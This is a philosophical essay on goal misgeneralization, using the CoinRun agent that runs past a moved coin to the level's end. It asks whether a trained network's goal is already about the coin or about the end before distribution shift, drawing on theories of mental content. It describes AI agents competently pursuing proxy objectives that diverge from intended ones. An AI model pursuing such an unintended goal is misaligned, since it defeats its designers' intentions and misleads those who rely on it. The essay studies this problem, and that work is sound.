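# Whether a trained network's goal has settled content before distribution shift

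## Two goals that agree in training, and the question they raise

Engineers train a neural network to act by rewarding the behaviour they want, and they hope it ends up with the goal they had in mind. Sometimes a second, simpler goal would have earned the same reward in every training situation. This is a safety problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because the two goals can lead to different behaviour once the system is in use. It also raises a question in the philosophy of mind. If both goals fit everything the network did in training, is there already a fact about which one it has, and if so, what sort of fact is it?

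### The coin at the end of the level

In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun. In this small platform game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode. A generator produces the levels, so memorising one route doesn't help. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

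For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent jumped obstacles and dodged enemies as well as before, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

In reinforcement learning (training by reward), the *policy* is the rule that turns what is on the screen into actions; here it is a neural network. The *reward* is a number that the game gives out and that the training algorithm uses to adjust the policy. The CoinRun policy receives only pixels as input, never the reward. The *training distribution* is the set of situations that come up in training and how often each comes up, and a *distribution shift* is a change from those situations to others. Reaching the coin is the *intended objective*, and reaching the right-hand end is a *proxy objective*, one that requires the same behaviour in training. A level with the coin halfway along is a *distinguishing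 case* because the two objectives require different actions there.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give an exact version of this last idea. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward (with later rewards counting for less) that a policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the intended objective $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the same quantity under the proxy $\tilde R$. A level is non-distinguishing when

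$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

which means that every policy that does best by the proxy also does best by the intended objective. Training in such a level never penalises a policy for pursuing the proxy as well as possible. A level is distinguishing when some policy that is best by the proxy falls short by the intended objective. The definition is lopsided on purpose: it concerns whether training discourages the proxy, and the reverse case does not matter for safety.

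Whether the CoinRun agent literally ignores the coin, as the result is usually summarized, seems to depend on which trained agent one means. A policy that could not see the coin would still run into it sometimes, because the coin often lies on the way. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often, and their agent missed the coin less often than such a policy would, so the coin probably had some small influence on where it went. Agents whose training included some randomly placed coins missed it less often still. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with a different network and training algorithm, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible.

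"The right-hand end" is also an imprecise name for the proxy, because the original test fits an agent that heads for the end wall and one that keeps moving right equally well. Langosco and colleagues separated these by making the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going, which favours "move right". So a test that distinguishes the intended objective from one proxy can still fit several proxies equally well, and distinguishing between those takes a further shift.

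### What "goal misgeneralization" means

Alignment researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues say it occurs when an agent in a changed environment gets low reward because it continues to act capably "yet appears to optimize a different reward". Their formal definition replaces the word "appears" with a probability comparison between a goal-directed and an undirected source of the agent's movements. It also requires low reward at test but sets no threshold.

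Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that covers any learning system, with or without rewards. They count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there. A *train goal* is one consistent with the model's behaviour in training, and a *test goal* is one consistent with its behaviour at test. Reaching the coin and reaching the end are both train goals of the CoinRun agent, but only reaching the end is a test goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model's behaviour at test is consistent with some other goal but not with the intended one, even though the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires.

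The earlier definition lacks that condition about capabilities, so the two definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose the test coins sat on ledges that the agent could reach only with a kind of jump it had never learned, and the agent ran on to the end of the level. Its low reward and goal-directed movement would satisfy Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, but Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability.

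Both definitions are about behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that theirs does not require an internal representation of a goal, or any "desire" to pursue one, and that several goals can fit the same behaviour. A researcher who reports that the CoinRun agent's goal misgeneralized is therefore reporting only that the agent competently ran to the right. This does not show that the network had a goal about the end of the level before the test, or a goal in any richer sense.

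Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use a richer sense of "goal" in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They say a policy plans towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent with one learned model of how its world changes and another of how much reward each state brings. PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and scores the predicted results. In such a design, one can at least identify the part that does the scoring. The CoinRun agent has no separate part that predicts what the game will do next. Ngo and colleagues regard it as an open question how far "model-free" policies like this one plan towards goals implicitly, in their weights and activations. Anyone who asks what the CoinRun network's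 goal is *about* is either assuming that it does some such implicit planning or using a thinner notion of goal.

### Vehicle, content and Twin Earth

Suppose that some internal state of a network does steer it towards an outcome. Philosophers distinguish the state itself, the vehicle, from what it represents, its content. Egan's *How to Think About Mental Content* describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and is responsible for producing behaviour. In a network, that would be something like a pattern of activations. The content of a goal is the condition that would satisfy it, such as the player touching the coin. Someone could know the vehicle exactly and still not know what it represents.

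Content externalism is the view that content depends partly on facts outside the system, such as its surroundings or its history. The best-known argument for it is in Putnam (1975), *The meaning of 'meaning'*. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth and his exact duplicate on Twin Earth both use the word "water". Putnam concludes that the word refers to H2O when the Earth speaker uses it and to XYZ when his duplicate does, although the two are in the same psychological state. Later philosophers extended the argument from words to beliefs and desires. If they are right, the two men want different things when each wants what he calls "water".

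Externalism allows that thoughts are in the head, even though their content depends partly on things outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* compares this to sunburn. Damaged skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sunburn is still on the skin. Bartlett uses the example of a dollar bill, whose value can change while the paper stays the same. Some critics of externalism distrust intuitions about imaginary planets because those intuitions may vary between cultures. Others see no reason to credit two people with different concepts when their dispositions are exactly alike.

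In a Twin Earth version of CoinRun, a second laboratory's programmers give a reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end of the level and leave the coin there as decoration. As long as both laboratories' rules give rewards at the same moments, identical starting weights and random seeds would produce numerically identical networks, which would behave the same way in every possible level. An externalist may still hold that one network has a goal about coins and the other a goal about the end of the level. Someone who thinks that content depends only on what is inside the network must attribute the same goal to both. The externalist has the awkward task of saying which outside facts make the difference, since the two networks received the same rewards and only the programmers' rules and intentions differed.

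### What a network does, what it represents, what it is after

How an agent behaves, what its internal states represent, and which of the represented conditions serves as its goal are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. The CoinRun agent shows how answering one may not answer the others.

Langosco and colleagues' training method uses an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. In the runs with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the player stood just in front of the wall, but the actor ran on through it. The actor's behaviour suggests that the goal is to move right, while the critic's estimates suggest that it is to get to the wall. It isn't obvious that the network's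 goal is either of these, or to get the coin.

Representing a thing is also different from having it as a goal. An agent that dodges enemies must have states that respond to enemies, but we don't conclude that its goal is to reach them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* distinguishes indicative content, which informs its recipient, from imperative content, which is closer to an instruction. A goal needs imperative content. If researchers found activations in the CoinRun network that track the coin's position, that alone would show only indicative content, because the coin could be a target, a landmark for the end of the level, or scenery.

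### No evidence, or no fact

At the end of training, before anyone has moved a coin, the CoinRun agent's behaviour does not show whether it is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. This could be for either of two reasons, and the dispute depends on distinguishing them.

It could be a case of *underdetermination*, where there is a fact about what the goal is but the available evidence does not show it. On Putnam's account, the Earth speaker's word "water" already referred to H2O in 1750, though it would have taken scientists about fifty years to find that out. Shah and colleagues give a toy example closer to machine learning, in which an assistant learns to book flights from a user's past choices. It searches for weights on cost, stops and night flights that would explain those choices. In both choices it sees, the user took the only non-stop flight. The user's real weights, $[-1, -5,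 -3]$, fit this record, but so do $[1, -5, 2]$, which favour expensive flights at night. An observer with only the record cannot tell which weights the assistant has learned, but the assistant has stored one particular set, which anyone who opens the program can read.

It could instead be a case of *indeterminacy*, in which there is no such fact. If a novel neither mentions nor implies a character's blood type, rereading it will not reveal one. Likewise, if the CoinRun agent's goal is indeterminate, someone with the full training record, every weight and unlimited time still could not say whether it is about the coin or the end of the level, because nothing makes one answer right and the other wrong. The CoinRun network has no line of three numbers to look up, so we cannot assume that it resembles the flight assistant.

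Langosco and colleagues describe their case as a problem of unidentifiability, because several reward functions produce similar behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it. This limits what behaviour in training can show, and it is compatible with either diagnosis. Moving the coin doesn't settle the matter either, because recordings of the test would look the same in both cases. When the agent runs past the coin, one reading is that the test revealed a goal that had always been about the right-hand end. Another is that there was nothing yet to reveal, and the agent's goal became about the right-hand end only when the two objectives diverged.

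The difference affects what engineers could do before they deploy a system. If the evidence merely underdetermines the network's goal, better tests or a closer look inside the network might in principle reveal it. But if the goal is indeterminate, there is no answer to find, and the engineers would have to change the training or the network so that there is one.

There are four views on what settles the goal's content, and when. The first is that training history settles it, so the goal is whatever training selected the relevant internal states to bring about. The second is that the content stays open between the intended objective and the proxy until the system meets cases in which the two require different actions. The third is that the trained network's dispositions settle it, meaning what the network would do in such cases, whether or not they ever arise. The fourth is that the network's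 goal is whatever goal the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it.

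## The view that training history settles the content

In training, the CoinRun agent earned reward only by touching the coin. On the historical view, a goal state is about whatever training selected it to bring about, so the agent's goal was already the coin when training ended. By this account, the agent made a mistake when it later ran past a coin in the middle of a level.

A shopper who has always found the milk at the back of the shop may walk straight there on the day the staff have moved it to the front. We would say that she wanted milk and had a false belief about where it was. Likewise, the CoinRun agent's goal may be the coin, even though the state that guides its running misrepresents where the coin is. This description fits what the agent did both before and after the programmers moved the coin. It also explains how the agent can have failed, which is hard to explain if a system's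 goal is just whatever it turns out to do.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because the shopper would stop if she noticed the milk on her way, whereas the agent generally ran past coins that were on the screen. How much this difference matters depends on which facts about the past give a state its content, and supporters of the historical view disagree about that.

### A learning period with a teacher

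Historical theories of content grew out of a problem about error. Suppose a certain brain state occurs when someone sees a dog. On the simplest causal theory, the state means *dog* because dogs cause it. But a fox in poor light causes it too. We want to say that she mistook the fox for a dog, but the theory is equally consistent with the state meaning *dog or fox*, in which case she was right. Any apparent mistake can be explained away by adding another "or" to the state's meaning, so philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

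In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske proposed that a limited period of learning fixes a mental state's content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the proposal, a teacher trains the learner to produce the state in response to real dogs, but not to foxes, stuffed dogs or papier-mâché ones. Training ends once the state has acquired the function of responding to dogs. If a fox later triggers the state, the state still means *dog*, so it is false.

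In CoinRun, the learning period is the 200 million time steps of training, and the program that gives out rewards takes the teacher's place. Dretske's learner acquires a state that informs her of something. A goal is closer to an instruction, so we have to ask what the state brought about as well as what triggered it. Otherwise the proposal applies unchanged, and it implies that training makes the coin the goal, whatever the agent does in later levels.

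Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, objected that there is no principled point at which a creature stops learning. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before they settle on one use, if they ever do. This objection has less force for machines, because engineers stop adjusting a network's weights at a definite step. But they could have chosen a different step, and the network is the same just after training stops as just before.

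Fodor's more serious objection relies on that sameness. Suppose the learner finishes training, immediately meets a fox, and enters her dog state. If she had met the fox a moment earlier, while still in training, it would have triggered the same state. We might just as well say that she learned *dog or fox*. Similarly, if the programmers had put the coin halfway along the last training level, the agent would presumably have run past it. It may seem that the agent had learned only to go right, and that the choice of levels had hidden this.

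Fodor's objection relies on a counterfactual about what the learner would have done, but there is also one about how the teacher would have responded. A teacher who saw the learner produce her dog state for a fox would have corrected her, and a few corrections might have ended the habit. If the learner's response fixes the content, the state means *dog or fox*, and the CoinRun agent's goal is to go right. Dretske needs the teacher's response to fix it instead, which would make the state mean *dog* and the agent's goal the coin. Fodor complains that this brings in what the teacher *meant* the learner to learn, when the theory was supposed to explain how a physical state comes to mean anything.

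The complaint is easier to answer for CoinRun, where the "teacher" is a few lines of code. Nobody has to ask what the programmers wanted in order to find out how the code would have responded to a player who passed a halfway coin and ran on to the end. Anyone can run the program and see that it gives no reward. (Training with some randomly placed coins tests whether this response would have changed the agent.)

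It is less clear why the program's response to halfway coins should matter, since that response never occurred and so did not affect any weights. In the Twin Earth version of CoinRun, the two laboratories' programs would treat a halfway coin differently, but none ever appears. If the two identical networks' goals differ only because of those unused responses, it is odd to attribute the difference to history. Supporters of the historical view do better to point to what actually triggered the reward, which was contact with the coin in one laboratory and arrival at the end in the other.

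Dretske himself came to think that a history of selection can leave content open. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) recounts his example of a marine bacterium that thrives without oxygen. Its tiny internal magnets pull towards magnetic north and so steer it down into oxygen-free sediment. Someone with a bar magnet can lead the bacteria upwards to their deaths. This counts as a mistake by the bacteria only if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment. If their function is to indicate magnetic north, they are working perfectly. Dretske thought nothing in the case decides between these two functions, and moving the coin in CoinRun is much like bringing in the bar magnet.

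Dretske's 1986 remedy was to require that the creature be able to keep learning. On his account, its state is determinately about a distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect that thing. Otherwise there is a fixed list of nearer signs that the state could mean instead. Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, which fixes the list. A network stops learning when engineers freeze its weights. By Dretske's standard, it is therefore doubtful that the finished CoinRun agent has a goal that is determinately about coins, which is awkward for the view that training settles the goal's content.

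### Selection for and selection of

Dretske's later work belongs to *teleosemantics*, the family of theories on which content depends on function. Most supporters say an item's function is whatever past selection favoured it, or things of its type, for doing. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating or producing something and fail to do so, which is how these theories explain error. The selection need not be evolutionary. Papineau appeals to learning, Dretske to conditioning, and Garson argues that a process can count as selection if it retains some items rather than others, even if nothing reproduces. Training a network by reward also appears to count as selection.

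Fodor thought the disjunction problem would come back here. Suppose all the flies around a frog are small dark moving things, and nothing else there is. Then snapping at flies is exactly as useful to the frog as snapping at small dark moving things, so selection seems unable to favour one over the other.

The standard reply is that selection *for* a property depends on what caused the selection. Sober (1984) illustrates this in *The Nature of Selection* with a toy that has several levels, each with smaller holes than the one above. It contains balls of different sizes, and balls of the same size have the same colour. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which are green, reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones, because the balls got through on account of their size, not their colour. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia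 of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* applies the same distinction to the heart. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function.

Sober's distinction helps rule out one candidate goal in CoinRun. Reaching the end wall went along with the reward, as greenness went along with small size in Sober's example. But the program checked for contact with the coin, not for arrival at the wall, so training did not select for reaching the wall as such. In the second laboratory, the program checked for arrival at the end, so training did not select for touching the coin as such. The externalist can therefore point to a real causal difference between the two histories, even though the rewards came at the same moments.

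Rightward movement is harder to rule out. Going right caused the agent to reach the coin, and reaching the coin caused the reward. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how credit for a reward spreads backwards along such a chain in Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, it adjusts that estimate in the direction of the error

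$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the action that looks best there, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the way to the coin is a straight run to the right. The last step brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode, so its estimate climbs towards 10. The step before it brings no reward but leads to a situation worth 10, so its estimate climbs towards $10\gamma$. The estimate for a step to the right taken $n$ steps before the last one climbs towards $10\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a step taken fifty steps before the last one is worth about 6. The CoinRun agent learned with a different algorithm, but actions far from the coin also got some of the credit through its critic's estimates of future reward.

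Training strengthened running right because running right led to the coin. Rightward movement therefore played a causal role, unlike the colour of Sober's balls. Sober's distinction separates causes from properties that merely accompany them, but here two of the candidates are causes.

Those who think the goal was the coin can point out that training strengthened moving right as a means to reaching the coin, not the other way round. If a level had required the agent to go left for the coin, the program would still have given the reward. This seems to me the best argument that the goal was the coin, but the same reasoning applies to the coin itself. Touching the coin was worth strengthening only because it brought the reward, so the chain of means ends at the number 10 rather than at the coin.

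The same difficulty arises when biologists say what a trait is for. In an example of Neander's, selection favours an altered form of haemoglobin in antelopes because it increases their oxygen uptake. This lets them live on higher ground, where richer pasture improves their health and their chances of reproducing. All of these effects explain why the trait spread, so the whole chain seems to be its function. In CoinRun, the chain runs from key presses through rightward movement and contact with the coin to the reward, and the history of selection alone does not determine which link is the goal.

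Papineau's theory faces this difficulty directly because it is about desires. It holds that a desire's content is the effect that past selection favoured it for producing. But a desire for food leads to bodily movements, then eating, then nutrient uptake, then fitness. To choose among these effects, Papineau looks for the desire's *specific function*, roughly its most immediate effect at the level of analysis that treats the desire as a single working part of the organism. This is meant to exclude nutrient uptake and fitness, though philosophers dispute whether it removes all the indeterminacy.

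For a network, the result would depend on its organisation. Suppose one part of the CoinRun network marked a target on the screen and another part worked out how to get there. The specific function of the part that marked the target could then be to get the player to the coin. If the network instead only has states that make it press "right" whenever the way is clear, the most immediate effect of those states is rightward movement. Someone who knew the whole training history but nothing about the network's organisation would not know which case applied.

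### Frog food and small dark things

The standard example in this literature, a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, shows why two historical theories can imply different content given the same history.

Millikan's theory distinguishes the part that produces a representation from the part that uses it. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue uses it. To find the signal's content, we ask what had to be there for this mechanism to do its job in the usual way when it helped ancestral frogs survive and reproduce. That was food, so the signal means that there is frog food at that place, although the frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value.

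Neander starts from what the visual system responds to, meaning what causes it to do something. Selection can favour a system only for sensitivities it has, and no frog's visual system was ever sensitive to nutritional value. A combination of visible features triggered the response, so the signal means that there is something small, dark and moving.

The two theories therefore differ on when the frog is wrong. If an experimenter rolls an inedible pellet past it and the frog snaps, the signal is false on Millikan's theory and true on Neander's. Neander's theory still allows for errors, as when a frog with brain damage tries to catch the experimenter's hand.

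In CoinRun, the parts of the network that use a state's activity turn it into key presses. When those key presses led to a reward, the agent was heading towards a coin. A wall stood there too, but it did nothing to bring about the reward, so Millikan's method favours the coin. For states that instruct, Millikan looks at what they have the function of getting done, and a natural answer is again getting the player to the coin.

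On Neander's theory, the content of the agent's goal state depends on which features of the screen trigger it. The critic's estimates rose at the end of a level whether or not a coin was in view. If the goal state works the same way, it responds to the look of the end wall and is about the end wall. Some part of the network probably responded to coins as well, since the coin seems to have slightly influenced where the agent went.

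Shea's more recent theory, "varitel semantics" (2018), starts from *robust* outcomes, which the system produces in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely does. Selection, learning or the system's own survival must also have *stabilised* the outcome, and the system must produce it through internal states that stand in some usable relation to the environment, such as a correlation. The CoinRun agent reached the coin in many different levels, and learning stabilised that outcome, but the same is true of its moving right. The correlations don't distinguish the two outcomes either, since any state that tracked the wall in training tracked the coin equally well.

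None of these three philosophers wrote about CoinRun, and the table shows where their theories seem to lead when applied to it.

| Theory | Coin | End wall | Rightward movement | Reward itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan: what had to be so for past use to succeed | Favoured, because every reward required it | Present, but did not help to cause the reward | A means, which worked only because a coin lay ahead | The benefit, comparable to the frog's survival |
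| Neander: what the state responds to | Only so far as the network responded to the look of coins | Favoured, if the look of the wall set the state off | An effect of the state, where the theory needs a cause | Excluded, because the policy never receives the reward |
| Shea: which outcomes were robust and stabilised | Qualifies | Correlated with the coin, but a weaker candidate as an outcome | Also qualifies | A result of the actions, but also what did the stabilising |

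Theories that base content on what benefits a system tend to imply that the agent's goal was the coin, because only the coin gave reward. Theories that base it on what a state responds to tend to imply that the goal was the wall, because they can count only features that affected the network. So the claim that the agent went wrong when it ran past the coin follows from the benefit-based versions of the historical view, but not from the view in general. On Neander's theory, a state that indicates the end wall is correct when the agent gets there, whatever the programmers have done with the coin.

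Neander's theory covers only perceptual states, which leaves some room for compromise. The state steering the agent could represent the wall while the agent's goal is the coin, with the wall as a landmark. But then something other than Neander's theory has to explain why the coin is the goal.

Shea also allows for functions that come from a designer rather than from selection or learning. This would favour the coin, since the programmers designed the agent to reach it. Fodor's worry about relying on a teacher's intentions is less pressing here than it is for human minds, because we can accept that a machine's states get their content from people, as the marks on a road sign do. But if the designers' intentions alone fixed what a network's goal was about, no network could have an unintended goal, and there would be no need to check for one.

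Pietroski (1992) argues against benefit-based theories with an imaginary species, the kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads solely for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that no snorf are nearby, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski finds this hard to believe. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them, and a kimu might not recognise a snorf standing in front of it.

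The red flag in the kimu example and the moved coin in CoinRun both separate what the kimu or agent responds to from what made that response beneficial in the past. In both cases, it follows what it responds to. Pietroski takes this as a sign that the kimu wanted to see red.

Millikan accepts the conclusion that Pietroski finds absurd. On Millikan's view, a state can represent properties that do not cause it. Otherwise a tortoise could never think that there was food in a certain direction, because being nutritious is invisible and so cannot cause a perception. Price, who holds a similar theory, adds that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to look at something red.

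I find Millikan's reply less convincing for coins than for food. A tortoise can track nutritional value only through how things look, so it is natural to say that it uses the look of a plant to find food. But a coin is visible on the screen, so a network could learn to look for it. Shah and colleagues' agent had apparently hardly done so, since it did about as well without seeing the coin. The reward history does connect that agent's behaviour with coins, and perhaps this is enough to make coins its goal. But then a system can have a goal about something it barely detects, even though it could have learned to detect it.

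Agar suggests that the frog's signal means *small, dark, moving frog food*, which includes every property that helped to explain the selection. The equivalent goal in CoinRun would be to reach a coin *at the right-hand end*. A test level with the coin halfway along has no such coin, so neither stopping at the coin nor running to the end would achieve the goal. Bergman (2021) accepts that the content of the frog's signal is somewhat indeterminate, partly because this would explain why theorists who agree on the facts about frogs still disagree about what the signal means.

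### Functions and goals in machines

Butlin applies the historical approach to machine learning, though to explain which systems have goals at all. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and alters those that don't. Butlin argues that this is enough like natural selection to give a network's features functions, namely to produce the effects that caused training to preserve them. But having a function isn't enough for having a goal. A heart and AlexNet, a network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, both have functions, but neither seems to be pursuing anything.

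In Butlin's view, AlexNet lacks the kind of training history that a system needs to have goals. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the training process supplies the correct answer for each input, and its answers had no effect on which image came next. In reinforcement learning, a system's actions change the situations it meets, and the algorithm adjusts the system according to how its actions contribute to reward over an episode. Such a system comes to do things *because* of what they lead to. Butlin proposes that a system has goals if and only if its outputs come from a learning process that is sensitive in this way to what outputs are good for.

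The CoinRun agent clearly meets Butlin's condition for having goals. It still meets the condition after the engineers freeze its weights, because the condition depends on how the agent's dispositions came about, not on whether it can still learn. So the agent still had goals during the test and could fall short of them.

Suppose engineers recorded what the CoinRun agent does in a vast number of situations and trained a second network to copy it by supervised learning. The copy might run past coins just as the original does. Butlin considers such imitations and denies that they are agents, because the process that produced them was not sensitive to the results of actions. That is consistent, but it has the surprising consequence that two networks could behave alike in every level although only one of them had a goal. Engineers worried about what a system will do would have the same reason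 to worry about both.

Butlin's paper also leaves the choice between coin and wall largely unresolved, because it sets aside questions of representation. It judges an agent's actions by how much they contribute to greater reward. If "reward" means whatever the training program would reinforce, an agent that runs past a halfway coin fails by that standard in the first laboratory and succeeds in the second. This settles whether the behaviour succeeds, but it doesn't show that any state inside the network represents the coin.

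Cappelen and Dever apply externalism to what AI systems represent in their book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They argue that theories such as Putnam's and Kripke's can cover machines once we remove the parts peculiar to human beings. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that scores loan applicants. When SmartCredit classes an applicant as high risk, we might wonder how this output can be about credit risk at all, given that the network is only multiplying numbers. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer outside the computation, in the causal history that connects the output with high-risk borrowers.

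Suppose that SmartCredit's score depends almost entirely on a proxy, the applicant's postcode, because people with certain postcodes often failed to repay in the training records. On a historical account of this kind, the output still means that the applicant is a high risk. If she lives in one of those postcodes but would repay in full, the output is false. That seems right, because the bank treats the score as a claim about risk, and she can complain that it is wrong about her. She could not do so if it meant only that she had a certain postcode.

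This reasoning may not apply to the CoinRun network's goal. The bank and the applicant both rely on the ordinary meaning of "high risk", but the CoinRun network's outputs are key presses, which don't mean anything to anyone. If the network has a goal about coins, an internal state must have that content, and nobody reads or uses such a state the way the bank uses a credit score. The same contrast can arise within SmartCredit, since an externalist could hold that its output is about risk because of how people trained and use it, and that some activation in its middle layers is about postcodes.

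The disjunction problem also returns. The training records show who failed to repay only among people the bank had already approved. The history therefore connects the output both with risk in general and with risk among people the bank used to accept. The two differ once someone applies whom the bank would previously have rejected, and we have to ask again which of them the training was for.

Discovering that a proxy drives the computation in either system does not refute a historical account of its content. Someone who holds that the CoinRun agent's goal is the coin can accept that the network steers by the wall, or just runs right, and count this as a poor way of pursuing the coin. But an engineer who wants to know what the agent will do in a new level learns very little from being told that its goal is the coin, and would predict the wrong behaviour in most levels where the coin is somewhere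 else. Similarly, the bank's score may be about risk, but an applicant who wants to know why she was turned down needs to know that her score was high because of her postcode.

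## The view that the content stays open until the objectives come apart

Historical theories of content often fail to single out one goal. Philosophers who agree about the CoinRun agent's whole training record can still disagree about whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level. Most look for a further principle to settle the question, but perhaps no principle does, and when training ended there was no fact about which of the two goals the agent had.

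Two positions start from this idea but disagree about whether a later test can settle what an agent's goal was earlier. Suppose engineers finish training an agent in March and first move the coin in June, when the agent runs past it to the wall. According to the *indeterminacy view*, the agent had no determinate goal in March. It may have one from June onwards, but that doesn't change what was true in March. According to *temporal externalism*, the events of June make it true that the agent's goal was already the wall in March. Nobody could have discovered this in March by examining the network, because some of the events that make it true had not happened yet.

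### Newton's "mass" and the agent's goal

The indeterminacy view needs an account of how a state can be meaningful without meaning one particular thing. *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (Field, 1973) offers such an account for scientific terms, using "mass" in Newtonian physics as an example.

Newtonians thought "mass" named a single quantity, but relativity theory has two candidates for it. A body's rest mass $m_0$ is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass $m$ grows with its speed $v$:

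$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Even for an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so nothing the early Newtonians could measure separated them. They believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. They also believed that a body's mass is the same for every observer, which is true only of rest mass. Field concluded that there is no fact about which quantity their word referred to. It *partially denoted* both, or "partially referred" to them, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy has it.

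We can still say which sentences containing such a word are true. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, sets out the rule that goes with Field's account. If $A$ is the set of admissible interpretations, then a sentence $S$ is

$$\begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } S \text{ is true on every interpretation in } A,\\ \text{false} & \text{if } S \text{ is false on every interpretation in } A,\\ \text{neither} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

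Logicians call this kind of rule *supervaluation*. "Of two bodies at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum" is true, because it holds for both quantities. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is neither true nor false. If we add "and mass is the same for every observer", the combined sentence is false, because no single quantity has both properties.

Suppose the CoinRun agent's goal has two admissible contents, that the player touches the coin and that the player gets to the end wall. In a training episode that ends at the coin, the player has done both, so "the goal was achieved" is true. In a test episode where the agent misses the coin and reaches the wall, the same sentence is neither true nor false. On this view, the agent has neither succeeded nor made a mistake, whereas some historical theories imply that it has made a mistake.

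An indeterminate goal is different from a determinate goal with an "or" in it. A traveller who would be happy with either a window seat or an aisle seat has a determinate goal, and either seat satisfies it. The table compares the two kinds of goal by whether each was achieved in each episode.

| Episode | Coin | Wall | Indeterminate between coin and wall | "Coin or wall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: player reaches the coin beside the wall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
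| Test: player misses the coin and reaches the wall | No | Yes | Neither | Yes |
| Test: player touches a halfway coin, which ends the episode | Yes | No | Neither | Yes |
| Player dies early in the level | No | No | No | No |

The CoinRun agent's behaviour is some evidence against the "coin or wall" hypothesis. An agent that would be satisfied by either should stop at whichever it can reach sooner, but the CoinRun agent generally ran past coins that were closer than the wall. It might still have had this goal and been bad at recognising coins. Running past the coins isn't evidence against the indeterminacy view, which doesn't imply anything about what the agent will do in such a level. That makes the view harder to refute, but also less useful for predicting behaviour.

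Supervaluation also has the odd consequence that "Its goal is the coin or its goal is the wall" is true, because it is true on both admissible contents, even though neither half is true. Supporters reply that this is expected when there are exactly two candidates and nothing determines which is correct.

There may be more than two candidate goals, since moving right is also one, and the permeable wall was needed to distinguish it from reaching the wall. So if meeting distinguishing cases can make a goal determinate, it may do so in stages.

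### How much indeterminacy a theory can tolerate

Fodor used the possibility of such ties to argue against teleosemantics. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, replies that limited indeterminacy is harmless to a theory.

Bergman uses a puzzle of Kripke's as an example of unlimited indeterminacy. Any finite record of how someone has used a word fits infinitely many rules for using it in future, just as infinitely many curves pass through a given set of points. If the record were all that fixed meaning, no future use would be wrong, and the word would mean nothing. The vagueness of a word like "bald" is much milder. Some heads are borderline cases, but calling a man with a full head of hair bald would plainly be wrong, and people communicate with the word perfectly well.

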